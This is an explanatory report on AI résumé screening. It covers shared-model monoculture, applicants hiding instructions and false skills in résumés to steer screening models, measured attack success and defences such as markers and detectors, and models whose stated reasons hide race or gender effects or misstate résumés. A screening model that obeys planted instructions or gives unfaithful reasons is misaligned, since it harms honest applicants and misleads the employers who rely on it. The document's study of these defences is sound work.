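*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two employers who take turns hiring one person each. If both use the same ranking, the second employer takes the next name on the list, and a mistake about an applicant affects both. If they use separate rankings, the second employer's ranking adds new information. When the shared ranking is only slightly more accurate than the separate ones, each employer does better by choosing it, but together they hire worse people than if both had kept their own. Employers might still be better off sharing a screener if it is accurate and their own are poor.

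*Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) extended the analysis to many employers. A strong applicant needs only one employer to recognise her when employers evaluate applicants separately, but she has a single chance when they share an evaluation. The same number of people end up without a job either way, because the number of jobs is fixed. A shared evaluation also has advantages for applicants. Those who get one offer get several and can take the job they like best, and people who can't send many applications are at less of a disadvantage.

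Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that monoculture doesn't shut out more people, because the number of jobs is fixed. Only one employer can hire the applicant at the top of a shared list, so the others have to move down it. They also argue that a shared screener could combine the information from the screeners it replaces. In their simulations of 1,000 applicants, employers with separate, equally noisy estimates hired better people than employers sharing one such estimate, but employers sharing the average of all the estimates did best. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) similarly concludes that monoculture does not seem to gravely threaten overall welfare in its model of a hiring market.

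The point about the number of jobs is convincing, but it is little comfort to a person who keeps being rejected, and long unemployment can itself make a job harder to find. Hedden and Raghavan reply that a decent algorithm would respond to new credentials and recent work, so the same people needn't be rejected every year. They call a system that scores people only on things they can't change a caricature, but a vendor that reuses the same game results for 330 days comes close to that. The averaged screener is hypothetical, and they accept that it may be impractical to build because someone would have to collect every hiring manager's judgments.

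### Would different language models reject the same people?

Language models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so employers could get similar verdicts without sharing a vendor. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* by having 20 models from five companies rate 60 real résumés against 30 job descriptions. The researchers rated 450 of the 1,800 résumé-job pairs themselves. The models' ratings tended to differ from the human ratings in the same direction, especially among the more accurate models.

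They then simulated employers hiring for the same job, each of which interviewed its top quarter of applicants. With 20 employers using randomly chosen models, about 20% of applicants got no interview. That share would have been 0.3% (0.75²⁰) if each employer had picked applicants independently at random, and 75% if all had used one model's ranking, because they would have interviewed the same people. Using a mix of models therefore left far fewer applicants without an interview than using a single model, but still far more than independent selection would have. Some of the 20% were presumably poor fits for the job.

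When each employer could hire only one person, sharing a single randomly chosen model produced the worst hires of any arrangement that used language models. The best hires came from using the newest model from each company, even though those models' errors overlapped more than those of a random mix. In this test, accuracy mattered more than variety, which supports part of Hedden and Raghavan's case. However, all 20 models date from 2024 or earlier, and the researchers judged quality only by their own ratings.

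Bone and colleagues measured something similar in the ten newer open models they tested for age bias. They counted an applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models usually preferred her rival. Post-training raised the share of excluded applicants from 5.6% to 17.3%, whereas random choices would give about 1%. Most of the increase seems to have come from the models agreeing more about qualifications, which is what employers want. If all ten models judged every pair perfectly, half of the applicants would count as excluded. The difference by age is harder to defend. When profiles were otherwise identical, 20.1% of the older versions were excluded, compared with 14.5% of the younger ones. However, each applicant faced the same rival every time, while real employers have different applicant pools.

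Nobody appears to have measured systemic rejection among real applicants screened by language models. It probably happens, but when employers write their own requirements and set their own cutoffs, it should be less common than at pymetrics. Applicants can also rewrite their résumés between applications, whereas they couldn't change their stored game results at pymetrics. The models' inconsistency helps too, because someone near the cutoff may fail at one employer and pass at the next. These factors do little to help an applicant whom every model scores far below the cutoff, or whose file the vendor's parser can't read.

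An employer can't detect the problem because it sees only its own screening result for each applicant, while the vendor may have dozens. Bana advises employers to regularly let a random subset of applicants past the screener and see how they do. This would also give people who fail everywhere else some chance of reaching a recruiter.

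## How applicants manipulate the screener and how employers defend it

Applicants who keep failing at the first stage can rewrite their résumés for the screening software. In August 2026, Paul Lee, chief executive of the American captioning company InnoCaption, found about 1,500 characters of invisible text in one of several hundred applications for a legal and compliance job. The text was an instruction to any AI reading the résumé to treat the applicant as a top match, regardless of qualifications. Lee compared this to jumping a queue, according to 김 (2026), *“흰 바탕에 흰 글씨” 이력서에 아예 ‘AI 비밀 메시지’ 넣어…채용담당자들 ‘발칵’*, a Korean article relaying Business Insider's reporting.

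Prompt injection is the usual name for text that someone places in a document to steer the model that reads it.

### Why a model can take orders from a résumé

Most software keeps its instructions separate from the data it processes. If someone enters "Delete Everything" as their name on a payroll form, the program treats it as a name. A language model, however, receives the employer's instructions and the résumé as one stream of text, and it has been trained to follow requests in its input. A request inside a résumé looks much like any other, so the model may follow it.

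Developers try to prevent this by training chat models, which receive their input as separate messages, to give priority to the message that sets the rules. But training doesn't guarantee that they will. Roy and colleagues put the hiring policy in that first message and the résumé in a later one, and three of their four models still often followed instructions in the résumé when the prompt had no other protection.

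Résumés are a particularly risky input. Barach (2026) points out in *ResumeShield* that the applicant both supplies the document and benefits from a good verdict.

### Orders, hidden skills and ordinary lies

Suppose the backend applicant has everything the job requires except experience with automated testing. She could move her SQL work to the top of the page and describe it in the advert's own terms, which is ordinary tailoring. She could falsely claim to know automated testing, but a recruiter could see the claim and an interviewer could check it. She could also hide that claim where the software will read it but a person won't, which is called data injection, or hide a sentence ordering the model to advance her, which is called instruction injection.

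An applicant who has a chatbot polish a true account of her work is not using either kind of injection, even though models tend to favour the polished version. Data injection can also consist of true statements. Some applicants add long hidden lists of skills they may well have, or copy in the job advert's requirements word for word.

Data injection is older than language models. Applicants were hiding keywords in résumés years ago to get past keyword searches, and the trick still works on software that doesn't use a language model. It can also work better than hiding an instruction to the model, because a parser may discard an instruction that doesn't fit any of its fields, while a hidden skill goes into the skills field with the real ones. If the software finds "automated testing" in hidden text and accepts it, the backend applicant passes the earlier checklist, which she would otherwise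 fail.

### How common hidden text is

The best evidence comes from *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which searched 196,682 real résumés from hireEZ, a recruiting software company that took part in the study. About 83,000 came from a product that matches applicants to jobs and dated from July 2024 to November 2025. The rest came from several employers' applicant tracking systems and went back to 2019.

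The researchers' software flagged 2,030 résumés, or about 1%, for hidden text that seemed meant to influence screening. Data injection, mostly of skills, made up 90.5% of the cases in the first set and 95.7% in the second. The remaining 140 or so résumés, about one in 1,400 of all those scanned, contained hidden instructions to the model. At these rates, an employer with 2,400 applications would expect about 25 with some kind of injection, but only one or two with instructions.

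The 1% figure is uncertain. Zhang and colleagues call it a lower bound because the software may have missed some cases, but they also estimate that about 14% of its flags were wrong. They checked 100 résumés that two different detectors had cleared and found no injections, but that sample is too small to rule out missed cases. If 3% of the cleared résumés contained an injection, a sample of 100 would still contain none about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰). The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from just under 1% to about 4%.

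Zhang and colleagues' detailed results show that injections peaked and then became less common, although they write in their abstract that injections have become noticeably more common over the past one to two years. In the tracking systems, the rate stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% from 2019 to 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024, and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. In the matching product, it fell from around 1.5% in mid-2024 to about 1.0% in late 2025. The researchers suspect that applicants have become more cautious as employers have learned about the trick.

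The number of résumés with injections kept growing in the matching product because the total number of résumés grew faster than the rate fell. 김 reports a sevenfold rise between July 2024 and November 2025. If that refers to the number of résumés with injections, hireEZ must have been handling about ten times as many résumés overall by the end (7 × 1.5 ÷ 1.0), and the rise would reflect the company's growth more than any change in applicants' honesty.

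Other estimates vary widely. ManpowerGroup finds hidden text in about 100,000 résumés a year, roughly 10% of those it scans with AI, according to The Star's *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it* (2025). The company's head of data science told The Independent that the share among all its résumés was probably in the single digits. Greenhouse reported 1% for its own applications. ManpowerGroup may be counting any hidden text, including harmless leftovers from a template, but this can't explain the whole difference, since only about 2% of the résumés in Zhang and colleagues' study contained any text that looked hidden.

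In a Greenhouse survey that Fortune (2025) reported, 41% of American job seekers admitted using hidden text to get past AI filters. This is compatible with hidden text appearing in about 1% of all applications, which would happen if each of those job seekers used it in one application out of 40. Some of the people surveyed may also have counted visible keywords as hidden text.

Visible exaggeration is probably a much bigger problem. In Aka and colleagues' trial, one in five interviewed applicants had listed a required skill but showed no sign of having it.

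### What one added sentence can gain

*Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (Baxi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured whether injections changed applicants' results, which Zhang and colleagues had not done. Baxi and Xu's team had two models rank ten artificial résumés for an IT support job that required five years of experience. They then added one sentence to one résumé and recorded how many places that applicant gained. The sentence either praised the applicant in general terms or ordered the model to rate her above everyone else. Neither version added any qualifications.

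In some pools, all ten applicants had five years of experience. In others, half had five years and half had ten. The table shows the average number of places gained.

| Model and applicant | Sentence of praise | Order to the model |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, ten equal applicants | 4.2 | 4.1 |
| GPT-4o mini, ten equal applicants | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, less experienced applicant in a mixed pool | 3.0 | 6.5 |
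| GPT-4o mini, less experienced applicant in a mixed pool | 0.0 | 2.6 |

Among ten equally qualified applicants, an applicant starts in place 5.5 on average, so her average gain can be at most 4.5 places. With DeepSeek-V3.2, either the sentence of praise or the order moved her nearly to the top. Praise had little effect on GPT-4o mini, but the model was fairly responsive to orders.

The results for mixed pools are more worrying. Baxi and colleagues write that weaker applicants "occasionally" outranked stronger ones, but this understates the DeepSeek result, in which the applicant who added the instruction gained 6.5 places. Five of the ten applicants were weaker, so their average starting rank could be no worse than eighth, the average of places six to ten. A gain of 6.5 places from eighth puts the applicant at about 1.5, ahead of nearly all the applicants with twice her experience.

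These gains shrank as more applicants did the same thing, and almost vanished with DeepSeek-V3.2 once about 80% of the applicants in an equal pool had added the sentence. The main reason is that the number of places is fixed, so one applicant can move up only if others move down. Suppose m out of N equal applicants add the sentence and the model puts all of them above the rest. They then share the top m places, and their average gain is

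(N + 1)/2 − (m + 1)/2 = (N − m)/2

In a pool of ten, one such applicant gains 4.5 places, five gain 2.5 each, eight gain 1 each, and ten gain nothing. The measured gains fell slightly faster than this, perhaps because a sentence that appears in eight of ten résumés no longer helps the model distinguish the better applicants.

This does little to protect employers at the moment. If about 1% of résumés contain an injection, and far fewer contain an order, most pools are in the range where the trick works best. The trick also does little harm to any one rival. In a pool of ten equal applicants, one who gains 4.5 places moves each of the other nine down half a place on average, so none of them would notice.

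The crowding effect also depends on how the screener decides who advances. If a model scores each résumé in a separate prompt and everyone above a fixed cutoff advances, applicants don't compete for places, and the trick could work for all of them at once. They would crowd each other out only later, if a recruiter has time to open just the top 300.

These gains may be larger or smaller in real hiring. The experiment covered one job and two models, neither among today's strongest, and the applicants differed only in years of experience. The prompt contained no defence against injection. Real applicants also write longer and more elaborate injections than the single sentence used in the experiment, and these could be more persuasive or easier to spot.

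### Comparing the page with the file

A résumé file contains text that software can extract and instructions for drawing the page that a person sees. The extracted text normally matches the text visible on the page, so a large difference between them is good evidence of hidden text, regardless of its content.

Zhang and colleagues built two detectors on this principle. The first uses simple measurements of how visible each piece of text is on the page, then passes anything suspicious to a language model, which classifies it as an attempt to manipulate screening or an accident of formatting. The second gives an image-capable model a picture of each page along with the extracted text, and has it identify anything that appears only in the text.

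| | First detector (measurements) | Second detector (page images) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of flags that were correct | 86.1% | 92.7% |
| Average time per résumé | 1.35 seconds | 24.82 seconds |
| Average cost per résumé | $0.0001 | $0.0134 |
| Cost for 2,400 résumés | $0.24 | $32 |

The first detector costs less to run because only about 2% of résumés reach its language model. The second sometimes flagged visible text as missing from the page, and it often timed out on very long résumés.

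General-purpose detectors of prompt injection did badly on the same kind of files. The researchers tried three of them on 10,000 résumés, of which 100 contained injections. Two found only five and seven of the 100, because they look for text that sounds like an order, and a hidden list of programming languages sounds like any other part of a résumé. The third found 87 but also flagged almost every honest applicant. (The test can't show how much better the researchers' own detectors are, since the 100 cases were ones that both of them had already caught.)

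Employers may not need to detect hidden text if they give the model only the text visible on the page, for instance by turning each page into an image and reading the words from it. This will introduce some reading errors, but it removes both hidden instructions and hidden skills, and no one has to decide what the applicant intended.

### Telling the model which text is the résumé

Removing hidden text does not remove instructions written in the visible text. Employers can try to make the model treat everything in the résumé as evidence about the applicant, never as instructions.

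Roy and colleagues tested several ways of doing this. They planted text in résumés claiming, for example, that a manager had already chosen the applicant, that someone had waived the requirements, or that the model should accept looser evidence. They then gave each résumé to the models in five formats:

- as plain text, with no protection;
- after a warning that the résumé is evidence and never a source of instructions;
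- after the same warning, with markers where the résumé starts and ends;
- after the warning, with a symbol in place of every space, so that "wrote SQL queries" becomes "wrote^SQL^queries";
- after the warning, with the whole résumé in a code that the model has to translate first.

In the best configurations, the share of cases in which a model followed instructions planted in the résumé fell from about 96% to below 6%. The defence that worked depended on the model. With the warning alone, the researchers observed no successful attacks on GPT-OSS-120B. Combining the warning with symbols made MiniMax-M3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro much less likely to follow the planted text. Nemotron-3-Ultra kept following it even when the résumé was full of symbols. An employer therefore can't assume that a defence will still work after the vendor switches models.

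The symbols probably help because they label every word, so one is always right next to the planted instruction, while a marker at the start of the résumé may be several hundred words away. But they also change the format of the whole résumé, and Roy and colleagues didn't test whether honest applicants get the same decisions in this format. The small models that Chen and Xiao tested were very sensitive to layout, so this needs checking before anyone uses the method on real applicants.

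Barach's ResumeShield, a free program released in September 2026, combines filters with this kind of separation. It removes text that doesn't appear on the page, cleans up odd characters, and blanks out phrases that look like instructions. It then puts the remaining text between markers and tells the model to treat it as data. Barach tested it on 104 artificial documents, 72 of which contained injected instructions. Every attack succeeded with no defence, and 16.7% succeeded with the three filters alone. No attack succeeded with the markers, even without the filters.

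The test assumed that last result, because its "screener" was a simple program that Barach wrote to follow instructions outside the markers and ignore those inside them. Barach acknowledges this and expects the markers to work only partly with real models, as Nemotron-3-Ultra's behaviour suggests. The first version also can't read PDFs or word-processor files, which most applicants send.

In the test, ResumeShield's detector missed only four of the 72 injections, all of them visible in the résumé. Rewording an instruction can get it past a filter that looks for particular phrases, but hiding it creates a clue that a detector can find whatever the wording. If the applicant leaves the instruction visible, a recruiter may read it, and the better it works, the more likely a recruiter is to open that résumé.

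### Why this does nothing about false skills

An employer can use every one of these labels and still credit the backend applicant for the words "automated testing" hidden in her résumé. The prompt warns the model that the résumé is only evidence, and the hidden skill appears as "automated^testing" between two markers. But the employer has asked the model to look for testing in that evidence, so the model finds the hidden words and marks the requirement as met.

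Separation protects the employer's instructions, but it doesn't stop an attack that adds a false skill, because the model still follows those instructions correctly and applies them to false information. More than 90% of the injections that Zhang and colleagues found were of this kind, so an employer that relies only on separation is defending against the rarer attack.

| Defence | Hidden order | Visible order | Hidden false skill | Visible false skill |
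|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give the model only the visible text | Removes it | No effect | Removes it | No effect |
| Label the résumé as data | Works with some models | Works with some models | No effect | No effect |
| Test the skill later | No effect | No effect | Can expose it | Can expose it |

The first two defences are inexpensive and complement each other. Neither works for the last column, where employers can only check the claim with an interview, a work sample or a reference. By then, the applicant may already have taken an honest person's place on the shortlist.

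### Whether newer models still obey

Duke University's *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* quotes Neil Gong, one of Zhang's co-authors, as saying that "even a few years ago, these attacks would have been completely effective", which suggests that models have since become more resistant. But Roy and colleagues measured their 96% in late 2026 on some of that year's large open-weight models, so an unprotected prompt is still dangerous with at least some recent models.

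*Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence on the leading companies' closed models. In its recruitment test, the researchers asked each model to pick the best of five applicants. One met all three criteria (education, experience and skills), and the other four met two each. The researchers then added text to one of the weaker résumés. The table shows how often each model picked the best applicant before and after the addition.

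| Model | Order to choose this applicant | Irrelevant sentence | Fake endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.5% → 25.5% | 64.5% → 45.0% | 64.5% → 44.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67.5% → 94.5% | 56.5% → 47.5% | 83.5% → 41.5% |
| GPT-4o | 82.0% → 61.5% | 82.0% → 71.5% | 82.0% → 73.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80.0% → 55.0% | 80.0% → 51.0% | 80.0% → 74.5% |

Gemini 3 Pro, the newest of the four models, performed better when a weaker résumé contained an instruction to the screener, perhaps because it detected the manipulation and ruled that applicant out. The other three performed much worse, but only partly because they followed the instruction. An irrelevant sentence hurt DeepSeek-R1's performance slightly more than an instruction did, so some models may favour a résumé just because it contains extra text.

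False claims misled Gemini 3 Pro, even though it had resisted orders. When the weaker résumé claimed a glowing recommendation from someone important, the model picked the best applicant only half as often as it did without the claim. The model cannot check such a claim, and a real recommendation would be reasonable to consider. These figures are rough, because Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy before any text was added ranged from 56.5% to 91% across the study's recruitment tests.

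A warning in the prompt eliminated GPT-4o's loss of accuracy from orders and cut the loss caused by fake endorsements from 8.5 points to 2. Manipulation affected GPT-4o mainly when applicants were closely matched. When the weaker applicants met only one criterion instead of two, it picked the best applicant at least 98% of the time, whatever the researchers added.

Nobody appears to have published a similar hiring test on the closed models that the leading companies released in the second half of 2026. These models probably resist crude orders better than the models from 2024 and 2025. Progress on invented skills and endorsements is less likely, because a model needs outside information to detect them.

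### What to do about a flagged applicant

A detector can flag an applicant who hasn't cheated. Zhang and colleagues traced false alarms to decorative text the same colour as the background, fragments of watermarks left by file converters, and unusual headers and footers. Barach notes that unusual formatting depends on the tools and templates a person has access to, so false alarms probably affect some applicants more than others.

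In a pool of 2,400 applicants, the cheaper detector would flag about 31 people, including about four who had not tried to manipulate the screener. An employer that automatically rejected everyone flagged would reject those four over accidental formatting, and they would never learn why.

A flag is more reliable when both detectors raise it. Reviewers checked 100 résumés flagged by both and agreed every time, but they agreed in only 60 of 100 cases flagged by the cheaper detector alone. An employer could therefore run the cheap detector on everyone and the expensive one on the 31 flagged résumés, for about 40 cents. Both would flag about 20. Nearly all the wrongly flagged applicants would be among the other 11, whose résumés a recruiter could check in a few minutes.

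Even when the text is clearly an attempt to manipulate the software, the reader may not know who put it there. The reviewers judged intent from the text alone, and nobody asked the applicants. A résumé-writing service could have added hidden keywords without telling its customer, but it is much less plausible that one secretly added a 1,500-character instruction to the AI.

Barach recommends sending flagged résumés to a person, with the evidence attached, instead of rejecting them. The recruiter can then compare the hidden passage with the page, rule out a formatting accident, and run the screener on the visible text alone. If the passage still looks deliberate, the employer can ask the applicant about it. Hiding skills the applicant really has is less serious than hiding invented ones, and hiding an instruction to the model is worse than hiding a list of keywords. The employer can also reasonably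 take the job into account. Lee saw the hidden instruction as an ethical problem because he was hiring for a legal and compliance role, where integrity is part of the qualification.

The co-founder of Zerolook, a flight-search start-up in Zurich, found a hidden instruction in an application for an engineering job and barred the applicant from applying again, despite their relevant experience, according to 김. The ban may well have been deserved, but the company checked only a fifth of the roughly 350 résumés it received for two jobs for hidden text, so it would have missed any hidden instructions in the other 280.

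## Whether the model's stated reasons can be trusted

Many AI screeners give a reason with each decision. Recruiters read it when deciding whether to reconsider a rejected applicant, and employers may repeat it to an applicant who asks why they were rejected.

### Wrong, contradictory and irrelevant reasons

A recruiter can catch two kinds of error in a screener's stated reason by comparing it with the résumé and the verdict. Suppose the screener rejects the backend applicant, who has everything the job requires except automated testing. A claim that she has no SQL experience would misstate her résumé, and a claim that her skills make her an excellent match would contradict the rejection.

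The screener's stated reason could also be that she lacks automated testing experience. This is true and sounds like a good reason to reject her, but the screener might have rejected her even if she had listed testing. A recruiter can't tell by reading whether the reason affected the verdict, because the résumé, the reason and the verdict are all consistent.

A stated reason is faithful if it names what affected the model's decision. Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026), in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, distinguish two kinds of unfaithful explanation. An incomplete explanation leaves out something that affected the answer, and an unsound one cites something that didn't. If a model cites "no automated testing" when the applicant's surname lowered her score and her lack of testing experience made no difference, its explanation is both incomplete and unsound.

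### Opposite reasons for the same résumé

Karvonen and Marks published a pair of replies in which Claude Sonnet 4 screened one résumé under two names. The prompt described IT jobs at Meta, with more than 200 applicants for 20 interview places. The résumé listed about 20 years of mostly military IT work, experience as a supervisor and a degree in electrical engineering. The model accepted it under the name Tamika Williams (she/her) and rejected it under the name Todd Baker (he/him).

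Both replies contained praise for the applicant's long experience and leadership, and the same doubts about the military background, the résumé's presentation and the lack of modern technology. For Williams, the conclusion was that her core skills would transfer to a private company and that she was worth interviewing despite the format. For Baker, it was that the dated format and the military background might keep him out of the top tier. Neither reply mentioned race or gender, and each would look sensible to a recruiter who saw only that one.

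A different verdict within a single pair of résumés could be run-to-run noise, but noise can't explain why the model in this setting selected Black and female applicants for interviews 10 to 11 percentage points more often. Karvonen and Marks checked the reasoning for all 63 résumés whose verdict changed with the name and found no acknowledgment of race or gender. Some of those changes were probably noise too, in which case there was no effect of race or gender to acknowledge.

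Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for such omissions. In their method, a language model reads a few sample applications and proposes factors that might matter, such as gender or fluency in Spanish. Software then makes two versions of each application, one with more of the factor and one with less, and compares the verdicts. A factor counts as hidden if it meets two conditions:

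- it shifts verdicts in one direction more than chance would explain;
- the model's reasoning cites it as a justification in no more than 30% of the pairs where the verdict changed.

The researchers tested seven models on 1,336 pairings of résumés and jobs. The hidden factors, which affected decisions but which the models did not usually cite, were mostly race and gender. These moved acceptance rates by about 3 to 5 percentage points. QwQ-32B also favoured Spanish speakers without usually citing the language. The other six models cited it too often for it to count as hidden.

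Some of these findings may be false alarms, since about a third of the hidden factors across the study's three tasks (hiring, loans and university admissions) had confidence intervals that included zero. The study also gives some reason to take written reasoning seriously, because in most of the factor-model combinations not listed as hidden, the model had cited the factor.

### Where the reason comes from

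A model writes its reasons one token at a time, just as it writes the verdict. If it writes "reject" first, the most likely continuation is a list of points against the applicant. Some of the calculation behind "reject" still influences the words that follow, but nothing ensures that they describe it accurately. Training rewards explanations that read well, and these can be inaccurate.

Asking for the reasoning before the verdict helps somewhat, because the verdict can then depend on what the model has written. Karvonen and Marks suggest that written reasoning is more reliable on problems hard enough that a model needs to work through the steps. But a model can probably reach a screening verdict without writing anything down, and most résumés contain enough strengths and gaps to justify advancing or rejecting the applicant. In an exploratory analysis of some models' internal processing, Karvonen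 and Marks also found signs of race- and gender-related processing that did not appear in the written reasoning, but they tested too few models to draw firm conclusions.

### What happens to the reason when an attack works

Roy and colleagues checked whether a model's reasons stay consistent when someone tries to change its verdict. The attempts came from either a user without the authority to change it or text planted in a résumé. The researchers compared the model's reasons before and after the attack in 2,191 cases where its original verdict was the opposite of what the attacker wanted.

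| Result of the attack | Cases | New problems in the reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict reversed | 93 | 93 (100%) |
| Verdict unchanged | 2,098 | 8 (0.4%) |

Roy and colleagues count a reason as faulty if it is inconsistent with the résumé, the screening rules or the permissions in force, though they don't define "problem" precisely. In one example, an attack changed the model's decision from reject to shortlist, and the model changed a requirement from "not met" to "met" although the résumé was the same. In another, the model switched to rejecting the applicant but still gave reasons for shortlisting her.

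The 100% figure follows largely from that definition. Suppose the model correctly rejects the backend applicant because she lacks the testing that the rules require, and an attack then gets her onto the shortlist. If the stated reason is still that she lacks testing, it contradicts the new verdict. If the reason is that she has testing, it misstates the résumé, and if it is that someone waived the requirement, it misstates the permissions. No accurate reason could support the new verdict, so every successful attack on a correct verdict produces one of these problems. Some attacks even included an instruction to mark every requirement as met.

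The 0.4% is more informative, because a model that keeps its verdict could easily have kept its reasons too. Five of the eight cases came from MiniMax-M3 and three from DeepSeek-V4-Pro. An employer who tests a screener only by checking whether attacks change the verdict would miss these cases. The audit counted only new problems, so it doesn't show how often the reasons were already wrong before the attacks.

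### How often models get résumé facts wrong

No one seems to have published a count of the factual errors in the reasons that today's leading models give for their screening decisions. The available figures come from related tasks.

The highest error rates come from résumé writing. Takano (2026), in *Mitigating Fabrication in Multi-Stage LLM Pipelines for Hiring*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite ten invented résumés to suit particular jobs. Of the 60 rewritten résumés, 58 contained at least one unsupported claim, and the average was 6.8 per résumé. These included invented experience and smaller changes, such as dropping "basic" before a skill. When the prompt strictly forbade unsupported additions, half of the résumés still contained at least one, though the average fell to 0.92. Without that instruction, the newer Claude Fable 5 made unsupported claims in 18 of 20 résumés.

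Models probably invent far less when explaining a screening decision than when rewriting a résumé, because a request to improve a résumé invites embellishment. But one type of error could easily carry over. Takano added to each job advert a requirement that the applicant didn't meet, and in one set of runs Sonnet 4.6 added it to the résumé 47% of the time. Fable 5 did so in 2 of 19 cases, or about 10%. A screener also reads the advert and the résumé together, so it could credit the applicant with a qualification that appears only in the advert.

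Models read résumés more accurately than they rewrite them, but they still make errors. In *Layout-Aware Parsing Meets Efficient LLMs* (2025), Claude 4 extracted 96–98% of dates correctly from artificial résumés, depending on how the software prepared the text. Its accuracy was 73–83% for longer passages, such as job descriptions. One wrong date can change five years of experience to four. At 97% accuracy per date, and if errors are independent, a résumé with ten dates has a 26% chance of at least one error (1 − 0.97¹⁰).

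The test closest to screening is Roy and colleagues' checklist, in which the weakest of four open-weight models overlooked about three-quarters of the missing requirements. *JobResQA* (Carrino, Estrella and colleagues, 2026) tested open-weight models on 581 recruiter-style questions about résumés and job descriptions in five languages. The models did worse in Italian, German and Chinese than in English and Spanish, so applicants who write in those three languages may be more likely to get a reason that misstates their résumé.

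### Summaries that affect later verdicts

In some systems, one model summarises each résumé and a recruiter or another model judges the summary. Any slant in the first model's wording can affect the verdict.

For *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) generated nearly a million summaries of artificial résumés, changing only the applicant's name to signal one of eight combinations of race and gender. Each summary had three factual sentences and a fourth that explained how well the applicant's experience suited the job. The factual sentences hardly changed with the name, but the fourth sometimes did. For a chief executive's job, Llama 3.1 8B described one applicant as able to direct staff and work with the board. Under another name, it credited the same applicant with staff management and fiscal accountability, which sounds more like a description of someone who has already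 done the job.

Two models then scored each applicant's fit from 1 to 10, and the researchers compared all 28 possible pairs of the eight names. If k of the eight versions reach the cutoff, the share of pairs with different verdicts is

Flip rate = k(8 − k) ÷ 28

For example, if seven versions pass and one fails, the flip rate is 7 ÷ 28, or 25%. The next table gives the average flip rate across 5,000 sets of eight, with a cutoff of 6.

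| What the judging model read | GPT-4o mini as judge | Gemma as judge |
|---|---|---|
| The résumé itself | 5.6% | 2.9% |
| The full summary | 4.4% | 4.4% |
| Only the sentence on fit | 8.8% | 10.2% |

Verdicts depended most on the name when the judge saw only the sentence on fit. Reading the full summary instead of the résumé made one judge slightly more consistent and the other slightly less. Summaries are riskier when their wording varies a lot. In the tenth of cases where the fourth sentence varied most in how active it made the applicant sound, fit scores differed by at least two points 15.2% of the time when the judge read the full summary and 7.2% when it read the résumé.

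No group consistently gained or lost from the summaries, so an audit that compares average scores by race and gender would find nothing wrong. Much of the variation had little to do with names. When changing the name changed the fourth sentence a lot, rerunning the model with the same name also changed it a lot in 72–88% of cases. Nghiem and colleagues therefore suggest generating each summary twice and sending the unstable ones to a person, which doesn't require knowing anyone's race or gender.

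All four summarising models were small or are now old, and the table uses summaries from Gemma, whose fourth sentences varied most. The judges were also models, so the results don't show whether a recruiter would react to the wording in the same way.

A résumé's wording may affect how a model describes an applicant more than the applicant's name does. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) had five models, most of them older, write short recommendations for 2,484 résumés, each in male and female versions. The models described the women as warmer and used fewer words such as "decisive" for them, largely because they were repeating stereotyped descriptions that the researchers had written into the résumés. When those descriptions were identical, changing the name, title and pronouns rarely made a significant difference to the wording. Different language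 in two applicants' recommendations therefore doesn't by itself show that the model reacted to gender.

### Change the fact that the reason cites

The most direct way to test a reason is to change the fact it cites and run the screener again. If the reason given for rejecting the backend applicant is that she lacks experience with automated testing, the employer can add a line about it to a copy of her résumé. The line doesn't have to be true, because the copy is used only to test the screener.

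Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tested this question on small open models. The "candidates" were possible answers to general-knowledge questions, not job applicants. When asked which film's director had died later, Llama 3.1 8B ruled out *The Hole in the Wall* because its profile didn't mention the director's death. Rastogi added a sentence saying that the director died in 2010, and the model switched to that film. An irrelevant sentence of about the same length didn't change its answer, so the stated reason seemed to matter in this case.

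The overall results were mixed. In one group of three models, when only one of the two sentences made the model choose the edited answer, it was the relevant sentence about 3.6 times as often as the irrelevant one. A second group of models showed no significant difference, and neither did the first group when the questions had six possible answers instead of four. Irrelevant sentences also had more effect when Rastogi added them to the answer the model had named than when they were added to one it hadn't mentioned. An employer who adds a line about testing and sees the verdict change should therefore also try an irrelevant line, in case any addition would have changed it.

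Rastogi's models also made many claims that could be checked without such a test. In about 32% of the rejections that cited a specific missing fact, the profile contained that fact.

A stated reason can be true even if addressing it in the résumé doesn't change the verdict. Suppose the cutoff is 70, the applicant scores 52, and adding testing to her résumé raises her score to 64. Testing mattered, but she still fails. The employer should therefore compare scores rather than verdicts, and average several runs of each version to reduce noise.

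### Remove something the reason leaves out

To learn whether anything besides the cited fact affected the score, the employer has to change a factor that the stated reason doesn't mention, such as the applicant's name or graduation year. If the score consistently changes, the stated reason is incomplete. Changing only the cited fact can't show this.

Luo and colleagues illustrate this with an older test in which GPT-3.5 chose between two applicants for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman. It chose the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped the applicants' genders and left everything else the same, it chose the older applicant, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations often cited age and personal qualities but never gender.

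Luo and colleagues use the test to bring a model's explanations closer to what affects its answers. After the model answers a question and explains its answer, a second model lists the facts in the question and deletes those the explanation didn't credit. The first model then answers again from what is left. They tried this with small open models on question answering, not hiring. One measure was the correlation between how much each part of a question affected the answer and how often the explanation credited it, where 1 is a perfect match. On questions with a planted hint, the correlation rose from 0.27 to 0.87 for Qwen3.5-9B and from 0.34 to 0.92 for Gemma 4 12B.

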